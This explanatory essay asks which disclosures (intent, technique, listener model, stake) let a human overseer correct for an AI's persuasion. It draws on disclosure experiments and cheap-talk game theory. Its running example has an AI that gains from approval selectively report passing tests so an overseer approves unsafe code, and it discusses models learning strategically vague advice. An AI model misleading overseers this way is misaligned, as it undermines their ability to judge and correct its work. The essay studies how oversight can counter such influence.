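# What a persuader must disclose for a listener who knows less to discount its influence

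## What would a listener need to know to discount someone's influence?

Persuasion means trying to change what other people believe or decide by sending them messages. The persuader can be a salesperson, a doctor, a political campaign or, increasingly, a conversational AI system. The listener usually knows less than the persuader about the subject and about why the message looks the way it does. The common remedy is disclosure. Many countries make advertisers label their advertisements, and some make doctors reveal payments from drug companies. The hope is that people who know a message's source will discount it, meaning they will move their belief back by some amount because of who sent it and why.

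Suppose an AI maintains a software system and proposes changes to it. A human overseer, meaning a listener whose job is to approve, correct or stop an AI, reads each proposal and the AI's message recommending it. Going by past experience, 30% of proposals are safe. The overseer approves a change that seems at least 50% likely to be safe. Based on the 30% alone, the overseer would reject every change, so each approval depends on something that raised the overseer's estimate, very often the AI's message.

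AI developers have begun to write rules for this situation. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the AI company Anthropic's Claude models should behave, tells Claude not to deceive or manipulate the people and organisations that direct it, and to influence them only through "legitimate means". Such a rule needs a test that separates manipulation from good advice, since both change the overseer's mind. Anthropic offers a rough one, treating it as a red flag if Claude would not feel comfortable sharing how it is influencing someone, or expects the person to be upset on finding out. A related test that an experimenter could run is whether the influence would still work if the AI disclosed it.

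That second test is appealing because of the idea that manipulation is hidden influence. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) find that definitions of manipulation depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Of these, disclosure most directly removes covertness. But the test doesn't specify what the AI has to disclose or how much of the effect has to survive disclosure.

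### Four disclosures about one proposal

Suppose the AI proposes to rewrite the code that decides which users may open which files. It reports that 40 tests passed and recommends approval. The AI, or the company that runs it, could attach any of four statements.

- Disclosure of intent reveals that the persuader is trying to move the listener, and toward what. "The AI wrote this message to get you to approve the change."
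- Disclosure of technique reveals how the persuader chose or worded the message. "The AI decided which tests to mention after it had seen the results, and it put the number 40 in the first line because early, concrete figures carry weight."
- Disclosure of the listener model reveals what the persuader believes about the listener, including how the listener errs. "The AI estimates that you start at 30% and approve at 50%. It expects you to give a list of passed tests nearly three times the weight it deserves, and it expects this message to bring you to 70%."
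- Disclosure of stake reveals what the persuader gains from each possible decision, and how much. "The AI earns one point if you approve, whether or not the change turns out to be safe, and nothing if you reject."

A label that identifies the persuader as an AI is none of these. Since August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI system, but this does not tell users what the system is trying to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) points out that EU rules on political advertising go further. Advertisers must name the sponsor and, where they use personal data for targeting, explain the main parameters and the logic of the selection. This comes close to disclosing a listener model, but it covers why the advertiser chose this person, not which mistakes the advertiser expects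 the person to make.

### How far the message should have moved the overseer

The 30% is the overseer's prior belief, held before reading the message. The updated belief is the one held after taking the message into account. How much the two should differ depends on how much more often safe changes come with such a message than unsafe changes do.

Suppose there are 100 proposed changes, 30 safe and 70 unsafe. The AI could truthfully report 40 passed tests for each of 27 safe changes and 33 unsafe ones, because it picks which tests to mention. Of the 60 changes that could come with this report, 27 are safe, so an overseer who receives it is justified in only 45% confidence that the change is safe.

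An overseer who takes the report at face value assumes that only about 12 of the 70 unsafe changes could produce 40 passed tests. That leaves 39 proposals, 27 of them safe, so the overseer puts the chance that the change is safe near 70%. The overseer should have raised the odds of safety from 3:7 to 9:11, a factor of 1.9, but raised them by a factor of 5.4, giving the report nearly three times too much weight.

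The AI did not lie here. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues give a medical version in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, in which an investigator funded by a drug company truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. The listener's belief shifts too far because they treat a selected fact as typical.

A listener who allows for selection can even take a recommendation as evidence against what it recommends. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) models a speaker who wants the listener to reach a particular conclusion. That speaker would present strong evidence if it existed, so a listener who suspects the motive can infer from a weak argument that there is no better one. If the AI wants approval and its best argument is that the new code is shorter, the overseer has reason to drop below 30%.

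### Suspicion and correction

To get from 70% back to 45%, the overseer has to change their belief about the proposal by the right amount, and distrusting the AI doesn't ensure that. Experimenters can easily make people suspicious without knowing whether they have corrected people's beliefs. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for a policy. A notice that revealed the bot's aim and instructions made people rate the conversation as more manipulative, and it cut the average change in their support from about 13 points on a 100-point scale to 6.3. The experiment had no benchmark for how far the bot's facts ought to have moved a careful reader, so we can't tell whether 6.3 points was too much or too little. Some of the drop may be plain resistance, which a warning can trigger regardless of the message's merits.

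Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) note in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* that accurate information is a fairly clear remedy for false information, but that there is no established response for a user who learns that an AI is manipulating them. They add that poorly calibrated warnings can make people too sceptical of AI-mediated information in general.

In 1994, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke proposed a model of how people correct unwanted influences on their judgment. *Critical Thinking Education and Debiasing* (Kenyon and Beaulac, 2014) summarises the model as requiring that people notice the influence, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control and mental capacity to adjust. Our overseer might meet most of these conditions, since the AI's message clearly pushed toward approval and a conscientious overseer wants to get the decision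 right. The size of the unwanted influence is harder to know, because the overseer can see that the message added 40 points but not how many of those points the report justified.

People who know everything about an influence except its size can correct for it too little or too much. Wilson and Brekke, quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010), review attempts to forewarn people about biasing information. In some studies awareness removed the bias, in others people adjusted too little or too much, and in others they did not adjust at all. Their main example is priming. People who have just been prompted to think of kindness tend to rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would. Once they realise that the idea came to mind for arbitrary reasons, they often rate the stranger as less kind than they normally would.

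In *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, Petty, Wegener and White (1998) gave 120 students a speech in favour of compulsory exams before graduation, from a speaker who had either praised or disparaged their university. Without a warning, students leaned toward the likeable speaker's view, with an average attitude of 0.18 against −0.35 for the unlikeable one on a standardised scale. Other students were told not to let their opinion of the speaker influence their ratings, and the difference slightly reversed, to −0.07 for the likeable speaker and 0.23 for the unlikeable one. Some students heard strong arguments and others weak ones, and the instruction did not widen the gap in attitudes between these groups, so the students had adjusted for the speaker without paying closer attention to the quality of the arguments.

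In a second experiment, the speaker's likeability had no initial effect on students who thought hard about the speech. The instruction made them correct for it anyway, so they became biased and found the unlikeable speaker more persuasive.

The remaining condition, being able to adjust, also fails more often than one might expect. Kenyon and Beaulac describe Baruch Fischhoff's work on hindsight bias, the tendency to think after the fact that an outcome was inevitable. Explaining the bias to people and asking them to avoid it did not work very well, and neither did giving them a reason to care about accuracy. The best remedy Kenyon and Beaulac found in the literature is to consider in detail how things could have turned out otherwise, but people seldom do this well without guidance. An overseer who has to review fifty proposals in a morning is poorly placed to try it.

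### Blanket and calibrated discounts

A blanket discount is the same for every message, whether or not the message deserved belief. A calibrated discount leaves the listener where the evidence alone would have put them. For the file-access change, the calibrated discount is 25 points, from 70% down to 45%, so the overseer rejects the change. If the overseer doesn't know the right figure and instead halves every shift the AI causes, they subtract 20 of the 40 points the message added and end at 50%. That still meets the threshold, so they approve a change that is more likely to be unsafe than safe.

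Suppose that for another proposal the AI reported every test it ran, and the evidence justified 70%. Halving the shift then leaves the listener's estimate 20 points too low.

Before any discount, the overseer puts the chance that a change is safe at 70% in both cases. A fixed rule can't work because it subtracts the same amount from both estimates, which leaves them equal. To measure the effect of this, suppose there are 100 proposals with a selective report, of which 45 are safe, and 100 with a full report, of which 70 are safe. A threshold of 50% implies that an unsafe change does as much harm as a safe one does good, so each safe change that goes in counts as +1 and each unsafe one as −1.

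| Overseer's rule | After a selective report | After a full report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 70%, approve | 70%, approve | +30 |
| Halve every shift | 50%, approve | 50%, approve | +30 |
| Subtract 25 points every time | 45%, reject | 45%, reject | 0 |
| Calibrated discount | 45%, reject | 70%, approve | +40 |

Halving makes the overseer less confident but changes no decision. Rejecting everything does worse than approving everything, because it gives up the full reports to avoid the selective ones. The ranking reverses once selective reports outnumber full ones by more than four to one. So an overseer who does not know how often the AI selects its evidence cannot tell which blanket rule is worse.

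With these numbers, the test of whether influence would still work after disclosure can give the wrong verdict. If disclosure leads the overseer to halve the shift, the selective report still wins approval, so it passes. If disclosure instead leads the overseer to subtract 25 points from everything, the full report fails, although it deserved every point. Both errors come from the overseer's reaction to disclosure, not from anything in the message. A better test would compare the belief that remains after disclosure with the belief that the evidence justifies, but somebody would have to know what the evidence justifies.

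### What the persuader may know better

The AI may be much better able than the overseer to work out the 45%. It may have better information about the facts, such as which tests it left out and how they went, and about itself, including what it gains from approval and how it decides what to report. It may also have better information about the overseer, since hundreds of earlier decisions can show how much weight this person gives to a list of passed tests.

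Marketing scholars have a similar scheme, the Persuasion Knowledge Model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. It treats a sale as a contest between what the marketer knows and what the consumer knows. *The Washing Knowledge Model*, by Nielsen, Bellger and Siems, describes both sides as drawing on knowledge of the topic, of persuasion and of each other. This list leaves out consumers' knowledge of themselves. The omission is harmless if people know their own habits at least as well as a salesperson does, but it matters a good deal when the persuader has kept records of those habits.

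A more exact list comes from psychologists who model how an ideal listener would treat advice. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, presented an early version, and *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) gives the equations. The speaker in the model values each action at

λ × (the listener's reward) + (1 − λ) × (the speaker's own reward),

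where λ runs from 0 for pure selfishness to 1 for pure altruism. For each thing it could say, the speaker weighs these values by the chance that a naive listener, one who does not question motives, would take each action on hearing it. It then tends to say whatever scores highest. The vigilant listener reasons backward from the recommendation to what the action is really worth.

If the AI gains only from approval and λ is 0, it recommends every change, so its recommendation should leave the overseer's estimate at 30%. If λ is 1 and the AI can tell safe changes from unsafe ones, its recommendation should convince the overseer that the change is safe. To place a real AI between these extremes, the overseer needs to know the AI's stake, how much weight it gives to the overseer's interests, and how it expects a naive reader to respond. In the model's simplest case, the listener already knows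 the first two. The third is part of a listener model, which the equations assume the speaker and the vigilant listener share.

For the file-access change, the overseer could reach 45% in two ways. One is to learn how strong the report is as evidence, which means learning that 33 of the 70 unsafe changes would also have produced it. The statement of technique given above hints at this by disclosing that the AI selected the tests, but it gives no frequency. The other way is to learn how much one overestimates the strength of such reports. The statement about the listener model gives this as a factor of nearly three, and dividing the overseer's 5.4 by that factor gives the correct 1.9. But the factor comes from the AI, and people don't know their own errors well enough to check it by introspection alone.

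## Does it help to know that the AI is trying to persuade you?

Intent is the easiest of the four disclosures to make. A company knows what it told its AI to achieve, and it can state that on the screen in one sentence without revealing its evidence or its records on the listener. Regulators have mostly required only a notice that the listener is dealing with an AI. In the British chatbot experiment mentioned earlier, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared both kinds of notice with no notice.

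### What the two notices did

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their experiment in the last week of July 2026, days before the EU's notice requirement for chatbots took effect. Each of the 1,500 participants rated one of 60 policy proposals on a 0–100 scale, chatted with a bot for two to six rounds, and rated the proposal again. The researchers took the proposals from an earlier British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, choosing ones on which AI had already proved persuasive. They introduced the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They instructed the bot to lead with compelling facts and research findings, and not to tell users that it was trying to persuade them.

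The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups of about 500. One group saw an ordinary chat window. Another saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, then a banner that stayed on screen throughout the chat. The third group's card also stated the position the bot would argue for, quoted its instructions, and said that it was instructed not to reveal its goal and would use facts, evidence and expert opinion. This group's banner included the words "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion".

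Support for the proposal rose by 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the fuller card. After adjusting for people's starting positions, the researchers estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points and ruled out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. The fuller card reduced the shift by 6.8 points. Only 79% of the people who saw the card could recall the disclosure afterwards, and the researchers estimate that it reduced the shift by 8.6 points among those who could.

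Compared with people who saw only the label, those who saw the fuller card agreed more strongly that the bot had tried to manipulate them (by 0.62 on a seven-point scale) and reported arguing back more in their heads (by 0.49). About 15.5% of them used a phrase of open disagreement in their messages, such as "not convinced", against 7.5% of people who saw only the label. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice, so they hadn't simply stopped listening.

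### Why the label did nothing

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the label gave participants no new information. In every group, 98–99% of participants said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

This can't be the whole explanation, because labels have also failed on people who did not already know that an AI wrote the message. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. The researchers told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing. Without a label, 31% of readers thought an AI had written the message and 39% thought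 a person had. With the AI label, 95% thought an AI had written it. Support rose by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label changed this by 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Calling the AI an "expert" may have softened the label, so a plainer one might do somewhat more.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found much the same in conversation. They had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held with an AI that argued against it. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert". Confidence in the belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, with no significant difference between the AI and "expert" groups. Only 45% of the "expert" group clearly described a human in their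 later comments, but excluding the people who recognized the AI did not change the result.

This is probably because knowing who wrote an argument tells a reader little about whether it is any good. The source matters more when it is what makes the content credible. A photograph supports a claim because a camera recorded the scene, and an AI label removes that support. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025) reports that labels on posts with AI-generated images lowered belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. Labels on text can make readers discount too broadly. According to *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), readers doubt such headlines even when they are true or a person wrote them, because they assume that AI did all the work.

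One result goes against Boissin and colleagues. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, a study with 554 participants, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people discuss COVID-19 conspiracy theories with an AI. Belief fell further among those who thought their partner was human, according to a review, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*. So an AI may lose some influence on some topics when people recognise it. Here the AI was correcting false beliefs, so losing influence left people's beliefs less accurate than they would otherwise have been.

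Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires roughly the same notice that made no difference in Britain. Providers can omit it if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that the chatbot is an AI. The European Commission wants providers to read that exception narrowly, so many chatbots will carry the notice whether or not their users need it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm CMS. The notice may well protect people who would otherwise mistake a bot for a human, and it lets them decide whether to talk to the bot.

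### When a warning about bias fails

A warning that an AI is biased is more informative than an identity label, but it can fail too. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments in which Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had 2,582 people write short essays. Some of them wrote with an AI that offered to finish their sentences and that the researchers had set to favour one side. In the first experiment, on standardised testing, people who wrote with the AI ended up almost half a point closer to its side on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. About 30% of the people who wrote with the AI accepted none of its suggestions, and their views shifted too. Reading the AI's arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect than writing with it.

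In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had measured their opinions weeks earlier. They warned some participants beforehand that the tool was biased and told others straight afterwards. Neither the warning nor the later disclosure reduced the shift in their opinions. "Nothing helped", says co-author Mor Naaman in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

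A warning did help in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Participants played doctors and sorted tissue samples by whether most cells were dark or light, with help from an AI that always erred in the same direction. A general warning about possible errors and biases made people less likely to pick up the AI's bias, though people with the AI still made more mistakes than people who worked alone. But participants who became suspicious could check the answer by looking at the cells again, whereas someone reading an essay about the death penalty has no such answer to check against.

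The British participants couldn't check much either, yet their notice worked. One difference is that people can easily recognise a bot that argues with them as an opponent. About three-quarters of the people who wrote with the biased AI found its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Someone who hears that a tool is biased and then sees only sensible phrases may conclude that the warning doesn't apply.

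The British card also identified the side the bot was on, but Science News compares the warning in the writing experiment to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, a disclaimer that doesn't indicate which direction to correct in. The British banner also stayed in view, and Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings have to appear in the moment, next to the biased suggestions.

It may also matter whether the ideas seem to be the AI's or the person's own. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people who write with an AI stop retrieving ideas from memory and start evaluating and elaborating on what it offers. A suggestion may already have set the topic by the time the writer rejects it. This would explain why people's views shifted even when they accepted none of the AI's words, which the other differences don't explain. However, none of these experiments varied the differences one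 at a time.

### What the halving shows

The finding that people moved 6 points rather than 13 is solid, but the cause of the drop is less clear because the card disclosed the bot's aim, its method and its orders to conceal the aim all at once. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they can't say how much each element contributed.

Disclosing the aim may have contributed less than it seems. People who saw no notice already averaged about 4.6 out of 7 on questions about whether the bot was trying to persuade them and how, and the card raised this by only about 0.6. That makes sense, since the purpose of a campaign's bot is fairly obvious when it argues for the campaign's policy. The orders to conceal were probably a bigger surprise, and they make the campaign look dishonest. People who saw the full card found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for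 it. If learning about the concealment caused most of the lost influence, an AI that openly recommends something would lose much less influence by stating its aim.

The bot also wasn't told which notice each person had seen, so it argued the same way with people who had read its instructions as with everyone else. This kept the comparison clean, but a real campaign knows what its notice says and could prepare its bot for forewarned users.

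The halving also doesn't show that people ended up nearer the truth. The researchers had software check 12,681 of the bot's factual claims, and it rated 95.7% of them accurate, with similar rates in all three groups. So people mostly discounted true statements. Discounting them could still be right, since a selection of true facts can mislead, but the experiment had no benchmark for testing this.

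*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) comes closer to a benchmark, because ChatGPT argued for the consensus among academic economists and was instructed not to fabricate evidence. It talked with 2,144 Americans about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the opposing party. The strongest version of this warning, which added a photo of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party, reduced how much ChatGPT corrected people's beliefs by 28%. Among people who had strongly held the misconception, 34% abandoned it without a warning and 22% did so after the strongest one.

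Republicans read that the bot leaned left and Democrats that it leaned right, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they discounted it. People who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, much like the British participants, and they ended up further from the expert view. So the extra counterarguing in the British experiment doesn't show that people weighed the evidence better, since people can also argue hard against a correct point.

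Another group in the American experiment read only that AI systems in general may be biased. The partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than this general warning did. That fits the idea that a warning needs to specify the direction of the bias, although hostility to the other party could explain the difference just as well.

### A direction without a size

An overseer who knows the AI's aim knows which way to correct, but not by how much. Suppose three AIs all want approval, and each can truthfully report 40 passed tests for 27 of the 30 safe changes. An AI with little room to pick its tests can do the same for 12 of the 70 unsafe changes, the AI in the earlier example can do it for 33, and one that can find 40 passing tests for almost any change can do it for 63. After seeing the report, the overseer should be about 70% confident that the change is safe in the first case,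 45% in the second and 30% in the third.

"The AI wrote this message to get you to approve the change" is true in all three cases. An overseer who takes the report at face value ends up near 70% each time, so the right discount is 0, 25 or 40 points, depending on how easily the AI could have sent the same message about a bad change. An overseer who knows only the AI's aim can't tell how easy that was, and can do little better than take the same amount off every recommendation.

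Defenders of intent disclosure can reasonably reply that some persuaders deserve a blanket discount. If a bot would argue for its assigned side regardless of the facts, its taking that side is no evidence that the side is right. The British bot was close to this. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested it beforehand, it refused only one of the 60 proposals, a flat tax, and it stopped refusing once they reworded the proposal.

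Suppose a bot argues for factual claims that people initially consider 50% likely, and it always raises their belief by 12 points, about as much as the British bot raised support. The table shows people's average squared error, the squared gap between their final belief and the truth (1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one), so lower is better.

| Listener's reaction | Half of the bot's claims are true | Three-quarters are true |
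|---|---|---|
| Accept the full shift | 0.264 | 0.204 |
| Halve every shift | 0.254 | 0.224 |
| Ignore the bot | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Resist only the false claims | 0.197 | 0.171 |

If a coin toss decides which side the bot takes, ignoring it works best, and halving its influence is better than accepting it in full. The British participants may therefore have discounted too little. If the bot is right three times out of four, accepting is best and ignoring is worst. Halving starts to do harm once more than about 59% of the bot's claims are true. Any blanket rule does much worse than resisting only the false claims.

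The reply works if listeners know that the persuader would argue the same side whatever the facts, but knowing that it is trying to persuade them doesn't tell them this. A doctor who recommends a medicine after examining you is also trying to persuade you, but the recommendation depends on what the examination found. DiGiuseppe and Robison told ChatGPT to persuade people, just as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told their bot to, and a card could truthfully have given the same warning that the bot aimed to change people's opinions. But the side ChatGPT argued depended on what economists think, so knowing which side it took was informative.

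The British participants may have worked out that their bot's side was fixed in advance, since the card quoted an instruction with the position already filled in. In that case, part of the halving was a reaction to how the bot got its position rather than to its aim of persuading them. It would be more useful to tell our overseer whether the AI would have recommended this change even if its tests had gone badly.

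### An experiment that would separate the elements

A better test would use factual claims with known answers that few people know, half of them true and half false. Participants would rate how likely a claim is to be true, talk to a bot that argues for it, and then rate it again. Everyone would know that the bot is an AI. The researchers would separately vary whether the notice names the bot's side, describes its method, and reveals that the bot was ordered to conceal its aim, which makes eight versions. In a second stage, a coin toss would decide the bot's side for some participants, and for others the bot would choose a side after looking at the evidence. The researchers would tell half of each group how the bot got its side.

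The main outcome would be how close people's beliefs end up to the truth. If a notice reduces the shift in their beliefs by the same amount for true and false claims, people are discounting the AI's claims equally, whether true or false. If it reduces the shift mainly for false claims, it is helping them tell good arguments from bad ones.

If answers vary as much as they did in the British experiment, about 1,000 people would be enough to detect a 6.8-point difference between the reductions for true and false claims. Detecting half that difference would take about 4,100. The researchers could then repeat the experiment with professional code reviewers and code changes already known to be safe or unsafe, to find out whether reviewers approve fewer unsafe changes in particular or fewer changes overall.

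## Does it help to know what the persuader stands to gain?

A persuader that discloses its intent lets the listener know which way to correct, and disclosing its stake seems to let the listener know by how much. If a car dealer always quotes $500 more than a car is worth, a buyer who knows this can subtract $500 and arrive at the right price. But a dealer who realises that buyers subtract $500 can quote $1,000 too much, and the buyer's correction is then $500 short.

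### Why a strategic adviser has to be vague

Suppose the overseer now decides what share of users will get a change, instead of approving or rejecting it. The right share is equally likely beforehand to be any value between 0 and 1, and only the AI knows it. The overseer wants to choose the right share, while the AI wants a share that is higher by a fixed amount, b, which the overseer knows. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the overseer's choice and the share that side wanted. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed this kind of advice, which economists call cheap talk because sending a message adds nothing to the sender's loss and the listener can't check it.

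Let b be 0.04 and the right share 0.50, so the AI wants 0.54. If the overseer believes any number the AI gives, the AI will say 0.54. If the overseer subtracts 0.04, the AI will say 0.58, and if the overseer subtracts 0.08, it will say 0.62. Whatever the overseer subtracts, the AI gains by adding 0.04 more than that to the right share, so the overseer can't rely on any exact number.

Vague messages can be believable. Suppose the AI says only "narrow" when the right share is below 0.42 and "wide" when it is above. The overseer responds to each word with the middle of the range it covers, which is 0.21 for "narrow" and 0.71 for "wide". When the right share is exactly 0.42, the AI wants 0.46, which is halfway between those two responses, so either word suits it equally well. Below 0.42 it prefers the overseer to hear "narrow", and above 0.42 it prefers "wide". It has no reason to lie, because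 a lie would move the overseer by 0.50 and the AI wants only 0.04 more than the right share.

The AI can use more than two messages if b is small enough. The same reasoning applies at each boundary, and it makes each range longer than the one below it by 4b. The ranges have to fit between 0 and 1, so the number of messages, N, can be at most the largest whole number for which 2N(N−1)b is less than 1. With that many messages, the overseer's expected squared error is

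1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3.

The first term is the error that N equal ranges would leave, and the second is the extra cost of their being unequal.

| b | Messages | What the messages distinguish | Expected squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 4 | Below 0.01, 0.01 to 0.18, 0.18 to 0.51, above 0.51 | 0.013 | 0.11 |
| 0.12 | 2 | Below 0.26, above 0.26 | 0.035 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | Nothing | 0.083 | 0.29 |

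The typical miss is the square root of the expected squared error. When b is 0.25 or more, the AI would say "wide" regardless of the truth, so the overseer ignores it and always chooses 0.50.

Knowing the stake protects the overseer from systematic deception, because the overseer chooses the middle of the range each time and the errors average out to zero. But the overseer still doesn't learn the exact truth. If the AI wants only 0.04 more than it should, the overseer's choice is typically off by 0.11, nearly three times as much. An overseer who was sure of the 0.04 would do better to let the AI choose the share. The share would then be 0.04 too high every time, a squared error of only 0.0016.

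Vagueness also hurts the AI. Its expected loss is the overseer's plus b², or about 0.015 when b is 0.04. If it could make the overseer believe exact, truthful reports, it would lose only b², or 0.0016. Both sides would gain if the AI could bind itself to a truthful reporting rule before seeing the facts, which economists call commitment.

The table shows the best results the overseer can get from a single exchange. There is always another outcome in which the AI's messages mean nothing and the overseer ignores them. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in the original proof that outcomes with ranges exist, so the result stands. Repeated exchanges help the listener more. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) analyses such exchanges, in which the listener can respond later to bad advice. Even when the adviser's known bias is very large,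 the listener can do better than by ignoring the advice.

### How language models advise when they have a known bias

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight language models in the adviser's role. They told each model the truth, the size of b and how it would be scored, and asked it to send one message. Software then estimated the truth from the messages, after learning how each model's other messages related to the truth.

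Like the car dealer at the start, the models gave numbers equal to the truth plus b. When b was 0.01, 99.5% of their numbers were within 0.002 of that sum. The software subtracted b and recovered the truth, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating. When b was 0.12, they averaged 0.82 on a measure of information where 1 means that the messages reveal everything, compared with 0.18 for the most informative outcome in Sobel and Crawford's theory. The results were almost the same whether the instructions told a model to maximise its own score or stressed honesty.

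People in laboratory versions of the game tend to reveal more than the theory's most informative outcome allows, so real advisers may be easier to correct than the theory predicts. If an AI's messages equal the truth plus a fixed amount, an overseer who is told that amount can subtract it to recover the truth.

However, vagueness would not have helped the models in this test. The software had already learned to subtract the exaggeration, so a model that announced the truth plus 0.04 lost 0.0016, while one that used the four vague messages would have lost about 0.015. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say their results don't show what the models would do where vagueness helps. They also found that some models can play the strategic game when prompted. When told how many ranges the theory allows, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct range in 84–99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65–80%, while the four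 models that don't reason before answering almost never did.

Training could bring out this behaviour without a hint. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan, in which agents learned the game by trial and error and their messages became less informative as the bias grew. An AI trained on whether overseers approve its proposals is closer to those agents than to a model that is given the game once in a prompt. The software listener had also learned from cases where it knew the truth, which few overseers can do. An overseer gets such cases only when somebody later finds out which changes were safe.

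### When the listener isn't sure what the adviser wants

So far the overseer has known b exactly. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, studied investors who don't know whether a financial analyst wants to inform them or to push the share price up. They found that any uncertainty about this prevents even an honest analyst from revealing everything. Coarse ratings, like the categories brokers use, arise on their own. Under some conditions, honest analysts can convince investors of bad news but never of good news.

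A simple case with our overseer shows why. Suppose half the proposals come from an honest AI that recommends only safe changes and half from an AI that recommends everything, and the overseer can't tell the two apart. If each AI submits 50 proposals, 15 of them safe, the honest AI recommends 15 and the other recommends all 50. Of those 65 recommended changes, 30 are safe, or 46%, so the overseer rejects them all. The overseer can fully believe advice to reject, though, because only the honest AI gives it.

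Disclosing each AI's stake solves this problem. The overseer can approve the honest AI's 15 safe changes and ignore the other AI's recommendations. Disclosure can't hurt in this example because each AI would recommend the same changes whether or not the overseer knew its stake.

Disclosure can do harm when it changes what advisers can credibly say. Li and Madarasz (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, compare a rule that forces an expert to reveal a bias with one that leaves it hidden, and find that in many cases both the expert and the listener do better when it stays hidden. In the earlier example of choosing a share of users, suppose the AI is equally likely to want 0.25 more or 0.25 less than the right share. If the overseer knows which, the AI can convey nothing, and the expected squared error is 0.083.

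If the overseer doesn't know whether the AI wants more or less, "narrow" and "wide" become informative again. An AI that wants more says "wide" whenever the right share is above 0.25, while one that wants less says it only above 0.75. The overseer should choose about 0.69 on hearing "wide" and about 0.31 on hearing "narrow", and the expected squared error falls to 0.048. "Wide" is informative here because it might have come from an AI that was reluctant to say it.

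This is a real objection to compulsory disclosure, but it matters less for an AI that proposes changes and gains when people approve them, because the overseer already knows the direction of its bias. In other settings, uncertainty about what an adviser wants can do more damage. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) describes work by Diehl and Kuzmics in which such uncertainty can prevent any informative communication when the adviser reports on several matters at once. The paper also reviews models in which a better-informed listener gets less precise advice, so an overseer who studies the code more closely may learn less from the AI.

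A different problem arises when the adviser may have no evidence to show. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) considers an expert who says nothing. A listener who knows that the expert wants a high decision suspects that the silence hides bad news, and makes a lower decision than if the expert's bias were unknown. That decision is worse if the expert had no information. In the model, compulsory disclosure of the bias hurts the listener when the bias is small. If our AI reported no test results because nobody had asked it to run any tests, an overseer who knew that it gains from approval could easily suspect it of hiding bad results.

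### What people do when they learn the stake

These models assume that listeners can work out how a given stake changes the advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested that assumption with six jars of coins, worth $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation reports that 147 students took part, some as estimators and others as advisers. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned money for guessing its value accurately. Advisers examined the jars closely and suggested a value to the estimators. Some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, and others when it was too high. In one group, a bold note under the suggestion told the estimator that the adviser earned more for high guesses.

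| | Adviser earns more for accurate guesses | Adviser earns more for high guesses, estimator not told | Adviser earns more for high guesses, estimator told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus the adviser's own best guess | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

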